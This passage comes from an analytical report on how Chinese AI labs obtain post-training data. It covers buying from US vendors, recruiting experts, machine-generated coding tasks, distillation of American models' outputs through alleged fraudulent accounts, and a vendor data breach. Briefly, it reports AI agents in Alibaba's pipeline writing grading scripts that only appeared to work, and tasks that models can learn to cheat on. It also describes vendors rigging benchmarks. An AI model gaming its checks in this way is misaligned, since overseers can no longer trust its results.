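A stronger form of the objection holds that China needs neither the imported people nor the imported data. Chinese labs do hire as if they can train people on the job. Wu and colleagues found that these labs ask for an average of 1.6 years' experience for technical jobs, compared with 5.5 years at American labs. The Chinese average is 3.4 years among advertisements that give a figure. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese labs' open engineering jobs are for campus recruits. Staying in China is also common outside AI. *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad is falling* (Udesky, 2026) describes a study in which most of the country's elite researchers had made their careers there.

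This argument is convincing about people but much less so about data, because the labs with the most staff are among the keenest buyers of data. ByteDance still had one of the largest AI workforces in China after losing nearly 70 specialists, yet it increased its outside purchases of data this year. Some of that money will have gone to Chinese vendors, but if a capable home-trained team made purchased data unnecessary, ByteDance should have been among the first to stop buying it.

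Two smaller labs fit the objection better. People familiar with DeepSeek told 硅星人Pro that nine-tenths of its researchers work on data, although the company also has a dedicated data buyer. A data seller said that Moonshot rarely buys from outside. If true, this casts some doubt on SemiAnalysis's belief that Surge's environments played "a huge part" in Kimi K2 Thinking, although Moonshot could still have made one important purchase.

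The kind of expertise also matters. Someone trained in Beijing can write coding tasks as well as someone trained in the US, but would struggle to judge a memo on American tax law. Z.ai has advertised for someone to win American business from the world's 500 largest companies, and such customers will expect a model to handle American contracts and accounts. Z.ai's own engineers can't supply that knowledge, so the company would have to hire American freelancers or buy their work from a vendor.

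### What people carry better than files

People can bring a lab more of what it needs for its next dataset than existing data can. A researcher who has ordered data before can say what to order now, and a vendor's reviewer can spot a task that a model will learn to cheat on. Mercor estimates that the leading labs have obtained only 2 to 5% of the data they need. Mercor profits if labs believe this, but if the estimate is even roughly right, the ability to keep making new tasks is worth far more than any one set.

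Data files transfer finished work better than people do. They contain thousands of hours of expert labour, along with tested rubrics and graders. Subject knowledge is the only part of the know-how that transfers well through both files and people. Files provide it in bulk, while a freelancer can apply it to new questions.

The mobility objection gives good reason to doubt that stopping the sales would keep Chinese labs from learning to make their own data, but it doesn't show that they would lose nothing in the meantime. Sales can also add to the know-how that people carry between jobs. Staff who learn part of a vendor's method on a long custom project take it with them when they change jobs, but they have to leave a finished dataset behind.

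## Whether Chinese labs can make the data themselves

A large Chinese lab could probably replace the expert data it buys from American vendors within a year. It would need a few months at most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Alibaba already generates hundreds of thousands of coding tasks. It would need the longest in subjects such as American tax law, where most of the experts live outside China and no program can check the work. The scarcity premise, that the buyer could not soon get similar data elsewhere, is therefore true only temporarily, and for much longer in some fields than in others.

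### What researchers told Lambert

Nathan Lambert, whose textbook describes the stages of post-training, toured Chinese labs in late April and early May 2026. In *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, on the newsletter Interconnects, he thanks people at Moonshot, Z.ai, Meituan, Xiaomi, 01.ai, Alibaba's Qwen team and Ant's Ling team. He had heard of OpenAI and Anthropic paying more than $10 million for a single RL environment, and the visitors wanted to know whether Chinese labs bought the same environments from American companies or had a similar industry in China.

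Their hosts replied that the data industry was of "relatively poor quality" and that it was often better to build environments in-house. Researchers spent much of their own time on this, and ByteDance and Alibaba also had their own labelling teams. Lambert connects the answer to a wider preference for owning technology. For example, Meituan, a delivery company, trains its own language models, while a similar American company would buy a service.

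Lambert's hosts said they responded to poor local suppliers by doing the work themselves. That is some evidence of independence, although critics of the sales could take the poor local supply as a sign of dependence, since it leaves labs to look abroad for good suppliers. The hosts may also have had little idea what their purchasing departments ordered, because Lambert noticed that Chinese researchers often showed little interest in business matters that fascinate Americans, including data sellers. ByteDance and Tencent, which both increased their outside purchases this year, are also missing from the list of people Lambert thanks.

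The labs' staff are better suited to making some kinds of data than others. Another traveller on the same trip, writing for the blog Interconnected (2026), calls interns the workhorses of the leading labs. Most are computer scientists in their mid-20s who went to Chinese universities and have not studied abroad. They can build a good coding environment but can't tell whether a supply contract allows termination at will. A lab could be quite independent of American vendors for programming data while depending on them for legal data, and general remarks about "the data industry" don't separate the two.

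### ByteDance's turn to outside suppliers

ByteDance has large data teams but still buys a lot of data. *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Z Finance, describes how the company shifted over about 18 months from internal data and its own labellers to large outside purchases. ByteDance's apps, including TikTok, record what hundreds of millions of people watch and click, but these records don't show how a doctor or lawyer interprets a vague request, makes a mistake and corrects it.

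ByteDance's purchases of coding data are harder to explain, because coding is where a Chinese lab should need the least help. The company had hoped to learn from its own engineers as they used its coding model. But the early versions were so weak that its business teams avoided them, and its programming tool, TRAE, first ran on DeepSeek and Claude Code. In 2026 ByteDance made its teams use the model and set aside more than $10 million for outside coding data. It worked with the American vendor Turing and with Chinese suppliers.

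Buying data doesn't prove that a lab had no alternative, though. In *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), another Z Finance article, a purchasing manager who has long worked with leading labs says the richest ones approved large budgets for both chips and data at the start of the year. Advanced chips were hard to get, the money for data was already approved, and more data seemed unlikely to make a model worse. The manager added that using outside vendors gives a lab some distance from material that may have copyright or privacy problems. A lab that buys for these reasons could stop without much harm to its models.

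Poor in-house data can also come from bad management, which a company can correct. People in the industry told Z Finance that ByteDance's standards for cleaning and labelling video were ahead of almost everyone's, including OpenAI's for Sora. They credited senior staff who worked on the data themselves. But nobody wanted to lead a similar effort for language models, because promotions went to people who published papers or designed new architectures.

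The big companies have since reorganised. ByteDance merged several buying teams into one company-level department in August. In September Tencent put Yao Shunyu, who already ran its models and computing systems, in charge of its data as well. According to Z Finance, the aim is to move faster from finding a model's weakness, to buying or generating an environment for it, to training again. Tencent also collects feedback from more than 50 of its own products. It should be able to learn from this feedback what data to make next, which it can't learn from a purchased dataset.

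### Siriser, Xpert and the government's plan

Alibaba and ByteDance now recruit experts directly, ByteDance through Xpert, launched in 2025, and Alibaba through Siriser, launched in January 2026. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which relays reporting by Rest of World, describes teachers, mechanical engineers and composers who turn their ordinary work into training examples. On a similar platform, TalentsAI, an architect in Shenzhen shows a model how to write building proposals and work out whether a project will be profitable. She said every task has to come from her actual work.

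A task usually pays 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) and can take several hours. Xpert says it has more than 50,000 experts. Nobody outside the company has checked this number, which could include students who signed up once as well as experienced professionals. Still, a lab needs only a small fraction of them. If one in a hundred were good enough and worked ten hours a week, they would supply 5,000 hours a week, enough to write 2,000 tasks a month at ten hours each.

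The low pay could harm quality. Someone paid 300 yuan for a task has good reason to finish it quickly. Both platforms' terms let them reject a submission and pay less or nothing for it, so an expert who spends an extra hour on a difficult rubric might still not be paid for the work. Alibaba's terms also allow it to sell the submitted work without paying the expert again, so it could supply other labs.

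ByteDance can also reach experts abroad without buying a finished American dataset. Z Finance reports rates of 100 to 400 yuan an hour for Chinese people with master's degrees or doctorates, and $50 to $250 an hour for overseas experts ByteDance hires through other platforms. For 2,000 ten-hour tasks, the Chinese experts would cost about $300,000 to $1.2 million and the overseas experts $1 million to $5 million. Both amounts are small for a company of ByteDance's size, but it is harder to find reviewers who can recognise good work in a subject nobody at the lab knows.

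The Chinese government is trying to increase the supply. On 3 June 2026 its National Data Administration issued a notice calling for industry experts to do more of the labelling, including writing example answers and grading outputs for RL, Novaknown reports. One of the notice's six lines of action is "tackling annotation bottlenecks", according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026). In August the agency extended its data-labelling pilots to 32 more cities, for a total of 39, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026).

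This shows that Beijing sees a shortage. The April draft of the plan described data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, according to the introduction to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets*, 2026). But the draft focused most on data for robots and other systems that act in the physical world, and the new pilots cover manufacturing and transport as well as healthcare, so some of the money may never fund the kind of legal, financial and office data that American vendors sell. A notice issued in June is also unlikely to have produced much usable data by December.

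### UniPat and other new vendors

Private vendors have grown faster than the government's programme. In January Kourabi and Patel reported that Chinese venture capital firms were trying to create local competitors that would charge less than the American vendors. One of the new companies is Li Kuan's UniPat. Huxiu's *前员工开的AI评测公司，阿里领投25亿美元估值* (2026) reports that Alibaba would lead UniPat's $300 million funding round at a $2.5 billion valuation, and that Tencent and Sequoia China might join.

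UniPat was founded only in late 2025. The Hong Kong Economic Journal, citing Bloomberg, reports in *阿里據報領投前員工創辦AI評測實驗室* that UniPat's founders worked at Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent, and that the company plans to sell detailed training and test data to other researchers and companies. Reports of the deal name investors but no customers. Huxiu says American labs have begun to cite UniPat's tests in their model reports, which is better evidence of quality than the valuation.

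One product from UniPat, a Chinese company less than a year old, closely resembles what American vendors sell. According to 硅星人Pro, ExpertEval contains 3,213 medical, financial and legal cases with about 22 scoring criteria each, which comes to about 70,000 criteria. Another product, SaaS-Bench, has models carry out 106 jobs in 23 business programs. UniPat has clearly learned to produce rubrics in large numbers, though neither product proves that it can match Mercor's quality.

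Other start-ups specialise. Copula Lab is developing long financial tasks in Chinese. Humanlaya looks for the emails, chats and business records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 staff at their peak, to rebuild the companies as simulated workplaces. 智能知识, founded by a former member of ByteDance's Seed team, runs one system to find experts and another to assign and check their work. Most of the new vendors are under 24 months old, and a few already earn more than $100 million a year, according to a letter by the American investment firm Dimension Capital that Huxiu cites.

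High revenue is poor evidence that these companies employ many experts. Z Finance reports that some grew quickly by reselling reasoning text generated with leading foreign models, and that many of the smallest sell almost only machine-generated data. Some founders admit they have no special technology and are trying the business for six months while the labs have money. The same letter from Dimension Capital names Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as suppliers to Chinese labs, so local vendors have not fully replaced the American ones.

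### Subcontracting, filler and rigged tests

The Chinese trade press reports serious quality problems in the country's data business. Z Finance, drawing on another outlet's reporting, traces a Beijing lab's order for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. The lab paid 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan an item. The main contractor kept nearly 40% and passed the work to regional data parks for 30 yuan an item. The parks kept about half of that and passed the work to campus agents for 12 to 15 yuan. The college students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan an item, or 3 to 6% of what the lab paid.

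The lab would check only 3 to 5% of the items. Contractors knew this, so they prepared the first 5% carefully and filled the rest with text generated by a script. The trick works only if the buyer checks the items at the front. With ten items chosen at random, the chance that all ten come from the careful 5% is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

Random checks would therefore catch the fraud almost immediately, as long as the checker can tell filler from real work. A lab can fix its sampling in an afternoon, but medical answers generated by a script might fool a software engineer, so the lab also needs a doctor to read them.

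Some vendors also rig the tests that create demand for their products. They publish a benchmark that nearly every model fails, then sell data that closely resembles it to labs worried about their scores. They can make a benchmark harder by using a grader so rigid that it gives zero to a correct answer reached by an unusual method, or by joining several unrelated jobs into one very long task. A model trained on such material may climb the ranking without becoming more useful. UniPat sells both tests and training data, so it has the same conflict of interest as Mercor, and its main investor would be a lab that it also tests.

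Labs have responded by comparing a model's scores with and without each supplier's data, but small gains are hard to detect this way. Suppose a lab trains one copy of a model with the data and an otherwise identical copy without it. If each copy attempts n test tasks once and passes a share p of them, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

± 2 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 tasks and a pass rate of 30%, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 6 percentage points. A dataset that adds 3 points could therefore easily seem useless, and a worthless one could seem to help. Repeated attempts and larger tests narrow the margin but use more computing power. Z Finance reports that labs often judge a batch by eye or on a very small model, and that one lab may praise a dataset that another rejects. Some of these disagreements may be due to chance.

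These faults support the critics in the short run, because a Chinese lab that lost its American suppliers couldn't place the same order at home and expect the same quality. But many of the faults come from an older labelling industry that developed around self-driving cars. The new vendors run their own expert networks, and those that deliver filler lose out when their data is tested. American datasets also contain many faulty tasks, as OpenAI found when it examined SWE-bench Verified, so the real difference in quality is probably smaller than these stories suggest.

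### How Alibaba generates coding tasks by machine

For coding, a lab can avoid most vendors by having machines create the tasks. Alibaba's Qwen Team explains one method in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which covers a coding model with 80 billion parameters. The method starts from working software and breaks it on purpose:

1. The team collects programs that already run and come with tests. Suppose one is an online shop that offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more.
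2. A language model or a fixed rule introduces a bug. It might change "£50 or more" to "more than £50".
3. The system runs the shop's existing tests. It keeps the bug only if a test now fails and passes again once the change has been undone. A change that breaks nothing goes in the bin.
4. A model writes the complaint that a user might send, such as "I was charged for delivery on a £50 order". The system removes the test files that reveal the bug, so that the model in training can't read the answer from them.
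5. The model in training tries to repair the shop in an isolated copy of the program, and the tests mark its attempt.

Alibaba's team made about 800,000 such tasks in more than nine programming languages, while Surge's experiment on Kimi used 1,700 tasks written by experts. These counts overstate Alibaba's advantage, since an injected bug is usually small and the experts' requests had many separate requirements. But a lab with 800,000 tasks can discard nearly all of them, keeping the hardest and most varied, and still have more than it could buy.

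The Qwen team also uses real repairs from GitHub, a site where programmers share and correct code. Each repair supplies a broken version, a fixed version and usually a test. An AI agent gets the program running and writes a script to grade attempted repairs. The script must fail the broken version and pass the fixed one. At first, some agents wrote scripts that only seemed to work. The team built a filter to catch these scripts, trained a special model to set up programs more reliably, and used another agent to remove ambiguous tasks.

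That experience matters because a finished dataset mostly leaves out the vendor's know-how in quality control. For coding, at least one Chinese lab has worked out much of this itself. It also has a system that runs many of these tasks at once on Alibaba's cloud. The gains Qwen models made in *SWE-Universe* are further evidence that such tasks can be useful.

The report also notes that heavy use of synthetic data can make a model too specialised, less varied in its answers and less able to adapt to other tasks. The team therefore used only as much of it as it needed in the training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and relied mainly on human-written code. Recordings of a model working in one harness also transferred poorly to other harnesses.

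Surge's experiment on Kimi K2.7 Code suggests another limit. Moonshot had already generated agent tasks on a large scale for an earlier Kimi model, yet K2.7 Code still improved after training on expert-written tasks. Expert-written tasks may teach skills that machine-generated tasks don't, such as meeting every requirement in a long request. However, more training on Moonshot's own tasks might have produced part of the same gain.

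### Subjects that no program can mark

Mathematics data suits machine generation for much the same reason as coding data. A program can compare a final number with the known answer, and proof-checking software can verify each step of a formal proof. A lab can therefore throw away failed attempts without paying a mathematician to read them.

Labs are extending automatic marking to less obvious subjects. To train a model to build websites, the Qwen team has another AI model judge the layout from screenshots against a checklist, while a program clicks the buttons to see whether they work. According to Huxiu, UniPat's Echo system has models estimate the probability of future events and marks the estimates once the outcome is known. Nobody has to write an answer key, but the feedback may take months and covers only questions that events can settle.

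A machine could produce a thousand versions of the lawyer's contract task by changing the renewal date and the notice period. If the contract required 90 days' notice instead of 60, the deadline would move from 1 November to 2 October, and a program could calculate that without a lawyer's help. These versions would teach the model to count days, but not to look for another way out of the contract or to mention state laws on reminders, because someone has to know that a good answer includes these points. An AI model could propose the missing criteria, but it would tend to leave out what it hasn't learned, which is what the lab is paying to add.

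A lab can still save experts' time by having a language model write the first draft. UniPat and Peking University did this for UniScientist, a research model with 30 billion parameters. According to SuanNi's *How UniScientist Beats GPT‑5.4 on FrontierScience Benchmarks*, a language model proposed research problems in more than 50 scientific fields, and experts spent one to two hours checking and annotating each problem. The trained model, which could run code, scored 33.3% on a test of scientific research, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

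At two hours each, 2,000 tasks need 4,000 hours of expert work, compared with 20,000 hours at ten hours each. This makes a shortage of experts less serious, but the drafting model then has a large influence on what the tasks cover. An expert who corrects someone else's question may fix every error in it without noticing that people in the profession would have asked a different one.

Labs also rework the data they buy to get more of it. 硅星人Pro reports that a lab may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000. The lab won't buy the same material again, so a vendor that has supplied data on one branch of law has to move on to another. Reworking gets more out of the branches a lab already has, but it can't supply data on a new one. Someone has to find new experts for that, whether the lab buys the data from Mercor or UniPat or hires lawyers through Xpert.

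### How long replacement would take

Nobody has measured how quickly a Chinese lab could replace American data. The estimates below are for a large company that already knows how to run RL and wants a first usable set of about 2,000 tasks, the size of Mercor's September dataset.

| Field | Main source of tasks | Estimated time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and small program repairs | machines, with automatic checks | under 1 month | fairly high |
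| Larger coding jobs | the lab's engineers, with machine help | 2 to 4 months | medium |
| Office work in several programs | Chinese experts and copies of office software | 4 to 7 months | low |
| Chinese law, medicine and finance | Chinese experts | 4 to 8 months | low |
| American law, tax and banking | overseas experts | 6 to 12 months | very low |

The estimate for Chinese law is four months: two for 250 part-time freelancers to write the tasks, one for checking, and one for trial training and repairs. If the first batch were poor and the lab had to repeat everything, the work would take eight months.

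Data on office work can add up to three months, because the lab has to build copies of software that respond properly when a model tries something unexpected. Many Chinese suppliers still avoid this by delivering fixed recordings. Data on American subjects adds two to four months, because the lab has to find and test experts abroad. Larger coding jobs should take about half as long as data on Chinese law, because the lab has the engineers and can automate many of the checks.

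Evidence from the Chinese market fits the upper end of these ranges. 硅星人Pro estimates that the move towards expert data reached China six to twelve months after it reached the United States. UniPat published its 3,213 cases within a year of its founding, but its founders were experienced, and it presumably went through many failed drafts that a new team would have to repeat.

The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Machine-written drafts might cut the writing from two months to a few weeks. A shortage of good reviewers would slow the work, especially if a lab needed ten subjects at once. If about 20 people can check one set in three months, checking ten sets at once would take about 200. ByteDance already has 1,000 to 2,000 people evaluating and cleaning data for its video model, so it could probably assemble such a team. A start-up like Moonshot would find it much harder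 and might have to buy from a Chinese vendor.

These estimates are also for a usable replacement, which could be worse than the original. A lab whose customers are mostly Chinese might accept a homemade set of tax questions that gives half the improvement of a purchased one, but a lab that wants to sell to American banks could need several more rounds to match the purchased set. The delay to the lab's next model could be shorter than either estimate, because the lab can keep training on the data it has already bought while its experts write more.

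The average depends heavily on which kinds of data the labs buy. The best-documented sale, of Mercor's software-engineering environments to Alibaba, is near the fast end of the table. Alibaba could have replaced them within about four months, unless they were far more complex than anything its engineers could write. It may have bought them because models can learn things from expert tasks that they can't learn from injected bugs. It could also have been comparing a supplier's work with its own, or spending a budget it had already approved.

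## Copied model outputs, public datasets and stolen data as substitutes

Instead of buying data or recruiting experts, a lab can train on the outputs of another developer's model, which is called distillation. These outputs can replace many of the worked answers that vendors sell, at a tiny fraction of the price. They are much worse substitutes for rubrics and RL environments, and a lab that already has good rubrics gets more out of the outputs it copies. Public datasets are a minor substitute. Stolen data could become a more important one, but there is little evidence for this so far.

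### Why a strong model's answers can replace an expert's

American labs have paid many lawyers to correct their models. If one of those models gets the supply-contract question right, its reply contains some of what the lawyers taught it. Another lab can collect thousands of such replies and fine-tune its own model to imitate them, just as it would with a lawyer's answers. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, describes Western labs distilling from human experts, through vendors such as Surge and Mercor, and Chinese labs distilling from Western labs and from each other.

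Copying a model's outputs is cheap. If a reply, including the model's reasoning, is 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long and the American lab charges $25 per million tokens, each reply costs 25 to 63 cents, compared with perhaps $100 for an hour of the lawyer's time.

A strong model can also do some of a human reviewer's work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, lists three uses for such a model besides collecting its reasoning: creating new training material, removing errors from a dataset, and grading another model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

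But a lab can't copy judgment from a model that lacks it. None of the attempts at the contract question mentioned the state laws that require a reminder. If the American model also omits those laws, a model that imitates it will learn to omit them. A lab that uses the American model to grade answers, without the lawyer's rubric, may give the incomplete answer full marks.

Such failures are common on harder work. In January the best model completed 24% of the APEX-Agents office tasks in a single attempt. A lab that copied one attempt at each of 2,000 similar tasks would get about 480 good solutions and 1,520 flawed ones, and it would struggle to tell them apart without rubrics. Newer models should do better, but labs most need experts for the tasks those models still fail.

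Copied answers also don't reveal the criteria that American labs used in training. A copying lab can ask the model to write a rubric for the contract question, but the rubric will be the model's guess at what a lawyer would check. The lab must also find new questions itself. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning sets contain around a million prompts, and that finding the prompts is now often the hardest part.

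RL also limits how much copying can help, because the lab still has to generate its own model's attempts on its own chips. In April 2026 Helen Toner, who leads the research centre CSET, told senators that distillation can speed up or skip some stages of development but can't be used to steal a whole model (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

### Anthropic's allegations and Beijing's reply

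In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying from its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it made a larger allegation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, covering about six weeks from late April, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP.

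| Lab | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading against rubrics, acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |

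These are Anthropic's own counts of traffic on its service, and nobody outside the company has verified them. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and it argues that the copying strengthens the case for limits on chip exports, which it already supported. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations also found that major Chinese developers had harvested American models' outputs through fraudulent accounts. That makes the basic accusation more credible, but not the exact numbers. The counts could also be too low, since they include only what Anthropic detected.

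Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the February exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them collected by MiniMax and Moonshot. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, had about 20 billion tokens. Judging by volume alone, the copied material could matter a lot to post-training.

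CNAS draws too strong a conclusion from the same estimate. It writes that the copied tokens, even divided among the three labs, would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens, so an equal third of the copied tokens would be about 8 to 21 times as much. The labs' shares were also far from equal. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share comes to at most 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set.

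Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but the rubric grading may have mattered more than that, because small RL runs don't need many grades. Surge's run on Kimi used about 14,000 attempts in total. If a tenth of DeepSeek's exchanges were gradings, they could have covered a run of that size. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was more likely running a small experiment or getting its own grading model started.

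When American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in July, the regulators called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments, according to Reuters in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry went further on 27 July, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

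Distillation is common outside China. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). His testimony doesn't confirm the ministry's claim about Chinese models, and the American complaint is mainly about fraudulent access and scale.

### What Chinese documents show about copying

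Chinese sources provide evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic. For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the material.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents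 working on programming problems.

These papers show that Chinese researchers openly copy model outputs and think it useful. They are weaker evidence about the flagship models, because most of the student models were small and GPT-4o was far from the frontier by 2026. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

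People with inside knowledge disagree about how much copying has contributed overall. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and model design. Toner thinks it unlikely to be the primary factor, and Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had the fewest alleged exchanges but makes some of China's strongest models. (DeepSeek could have copied from other American models, so its small count with Anthropic is weak evidence of independence.)

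Training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without it, could settle the question. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this because they don't have access to the starting model, the lab's own data or the copied data, and a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Whether weak data vendors push labs towards copying

CNAS argues that China's industry for expert data and RL environments is underdeveloped, so Chinese labs may depend on the outputs of American models for material that American labs get from vendors. If CNAS is right, Chinese labs copy these outputs because good expert data is scarce in China, and better access to vendors might reduce the copying.

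Interviews in China partly support this. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* draws on visits to most of the leading labs, including the three that Anthropic accused in February, and notes that all three were independent companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can use data from their other businesses, but independent labs have few sources besides the local vendors that Lambert's hosts rated poorly. The article calls distillation a shortcut for labs desperate for data, and expects that losing it would set some of them back only temporarily.

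Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, made after the article appeared, makes that explanation look weaker. Alibaba has plenty of data from its own businesses, recruits experts through Siriser and generates hundreds of thousands of coding tasks, yet its alleged copying is more than twice MiniMax's. If the allegation is true, a shortage of data can't be the whole reason for the copying.

Beren's simpler explanation is that copying is much cheaper than hiring people and gives much of the same quality. Beren's company, Zyphra, prefers copying for this reason. A lab that copies to save money would keep doing so even if excellent vendors were available, and would pay them only for what it couldn't copy. The little that reporters have learned about Alibaba's purchases fits this. They traced purchases of RL environments to Alibaba, and copied answers don't replace those environments.

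### A model built without copied answers

In June 2026 Microsoft showed that a lab can build a strong reasoning model without distilling another lab's model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model with about a trillion parameters, pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human-made text and code. Microsoft excluded text generated by language models as far as it could, and did not train the model on worked examples of reasoning before RL. The model scored 97.0% on a 2025 American mathematics competition and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, and Microsoft considers it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

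Microsoft avoids distillation on principle, arguing that a model acquires abilities faster by imitation but that those abilities lack the "steerability and robustness" needed for long periods of RL. Microsoft's scores don't prove this, because they don't show how the same model would have done if trained on copied answers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scored 60.1% on SWE-Bench Pro before Surge trained it. Differences in size, purpose and test set-up could explain Kimi's lead, but it gives little sign that Moonshot's alleged copying had seriously weakened its models.

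Beren also doubts that Microsoft removed every trace of other models' reasoning, since so much of it is now on the internet. But DeepSeek had already trained an early reasoning model with RL alone, and it worked, though it learned less efficiently and behaved a little oddly. Copied answers therefore seem to help a lab more by saving time and computing at the start of RL than by making RL possible.

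That saving matters more to a Chinese lab than to Microsoft, which pretrained its model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB200 chips. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, because the American company's chips generate the answers. A lab with money but too few chips can make up for part of the shortage by paying for those answers.

The benefit may be shrinking, however. Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before labs scaled up RL, when imitation accounted for more of a model's improvement. Using another model's answers well also takes research. Some teacher models unexpectedly make the student worse, and the best teacher is often smaller than the obvious choice. Some good teachers are now open-weight, so a Chinese lab can often learn from another Chinese lab's model instead of an American one. Surge, for example, had a Qwen model imitate Kimi.

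### Public datasets and the Mercor breach

Public datasets provide plenty of worked answers but little expert judgment. OpenThoughts 3 and the training data for Olmo 3 are free collections of reasoning examples, but they relied on other models as teachers, so training on them is a form of distillation from those models. Expert-written sets such as PRBench are mainly tests. A lab can train on them, but its scores on them will then be unreliable, and they are too small to cover many professions.

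Stolen data could give a lab much more. On 30 March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, including profiles of experts, video interviews, source code and other company secrets. ChinaTalk reported an alleged asking price of $1 million for a copy, which the seller could also sell to others.

It is unclear how much of this was training data. Toner told the Senate that much of it could probably be used to train advanced models, but ChinaTalk, which the testimony cites, was less sure. The size doesn't show how much was training data, since about 4,000 hours of interviews at a gigabyte an hour would fill 4 terabytes. ChinaTalk expected Chinese labs to try to get the data but gave no evidence that any had obtained it.

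The $1 million price for a copy is almost no evidence of what expert data is worth to a lab. It is less than Mercor pays its contractors in 16 hours, at more than $1.5 million a day, but it is within the normal range for 2,000 finished tasks. A thief can't charge what Mercor charges, because the buyer can't check the files properly beforehand, gets no help when a grader breaks, and takes a legal risk. A low price would also make sense if the files held mostly interviews and personal details.

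A purchased dataset leaves out the vendor's reviewer manuals, rejected tasks and records of what each customer ordered, but a breach could expose all of these. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor out of concern for its own secrets. If a Chinese lab obtained such files, its staff might learn more about making data from them than from years of ordinary purchases.

### When copying replaces a purchase and when it adds to one

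Copied answers replace purchased ones best when a strong model does the task well and the lab's own model doesn't. Lambert's example is a lab moving into a new subject, such as the research-level physics tested by CritPt, where American models were far ahead. The lab needs a few thousand decent solutions to get started, and paying physicists to write them would be wasteful. Copying helps less as the lab's model improves, because it gets fewer questions wrong that the stronger model gets right. A lab close to the frontier in a subject needs experts for the same reason American labs do.

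With RL tasks, copying makes a purchase more useful. Suppose a lab buys a set of tasks that its model completes once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 64 attempts at one of them, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6%

so the model would usually learn nothing from an all-or-nothing grade. If the lab first has the model imitate a stronger model's solutions, and this raises its success rate to 5%, the chance becomes

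1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

and RL can begin. Surge's office-work experiment followed this order.

Purchased rubrics also help a lab copy a stronger model. The lab can ask the stronger model for several answers to each question and train only on those that meet the rubric. It can also have the stronger model grade answers from the lab's own model, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude.

If Chinese labs lost their American vendors, they might need 6 to 12 months to replace their data on American law, tax and banking. Copying the outputs of American models could shorten the wait more for this data than for any other kind. The models can already answer many ordinary questions in these fields, so they could draft tasks, answers and rubrics within days. The labs would still have to find American lawyers and accountants to correct the drafts, which accounts for two to four of the 6 to 12 months.

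## From a better model to a shorter gap in months

A purchased dataset can save a Chinese lab five months of work but bring its next model forward by less than that. The lab may also be short of chips, it may already have copied many of the answers it needs, and much of its distance from the frontier has nothing to do with expert feedback. With these factors taken into account, the sales probably shorten the gap by about two weeks. The assumptions behind that estimate are rough, and the true figure could be less than a day or more than three months.

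### Why extra tasks need extra chips

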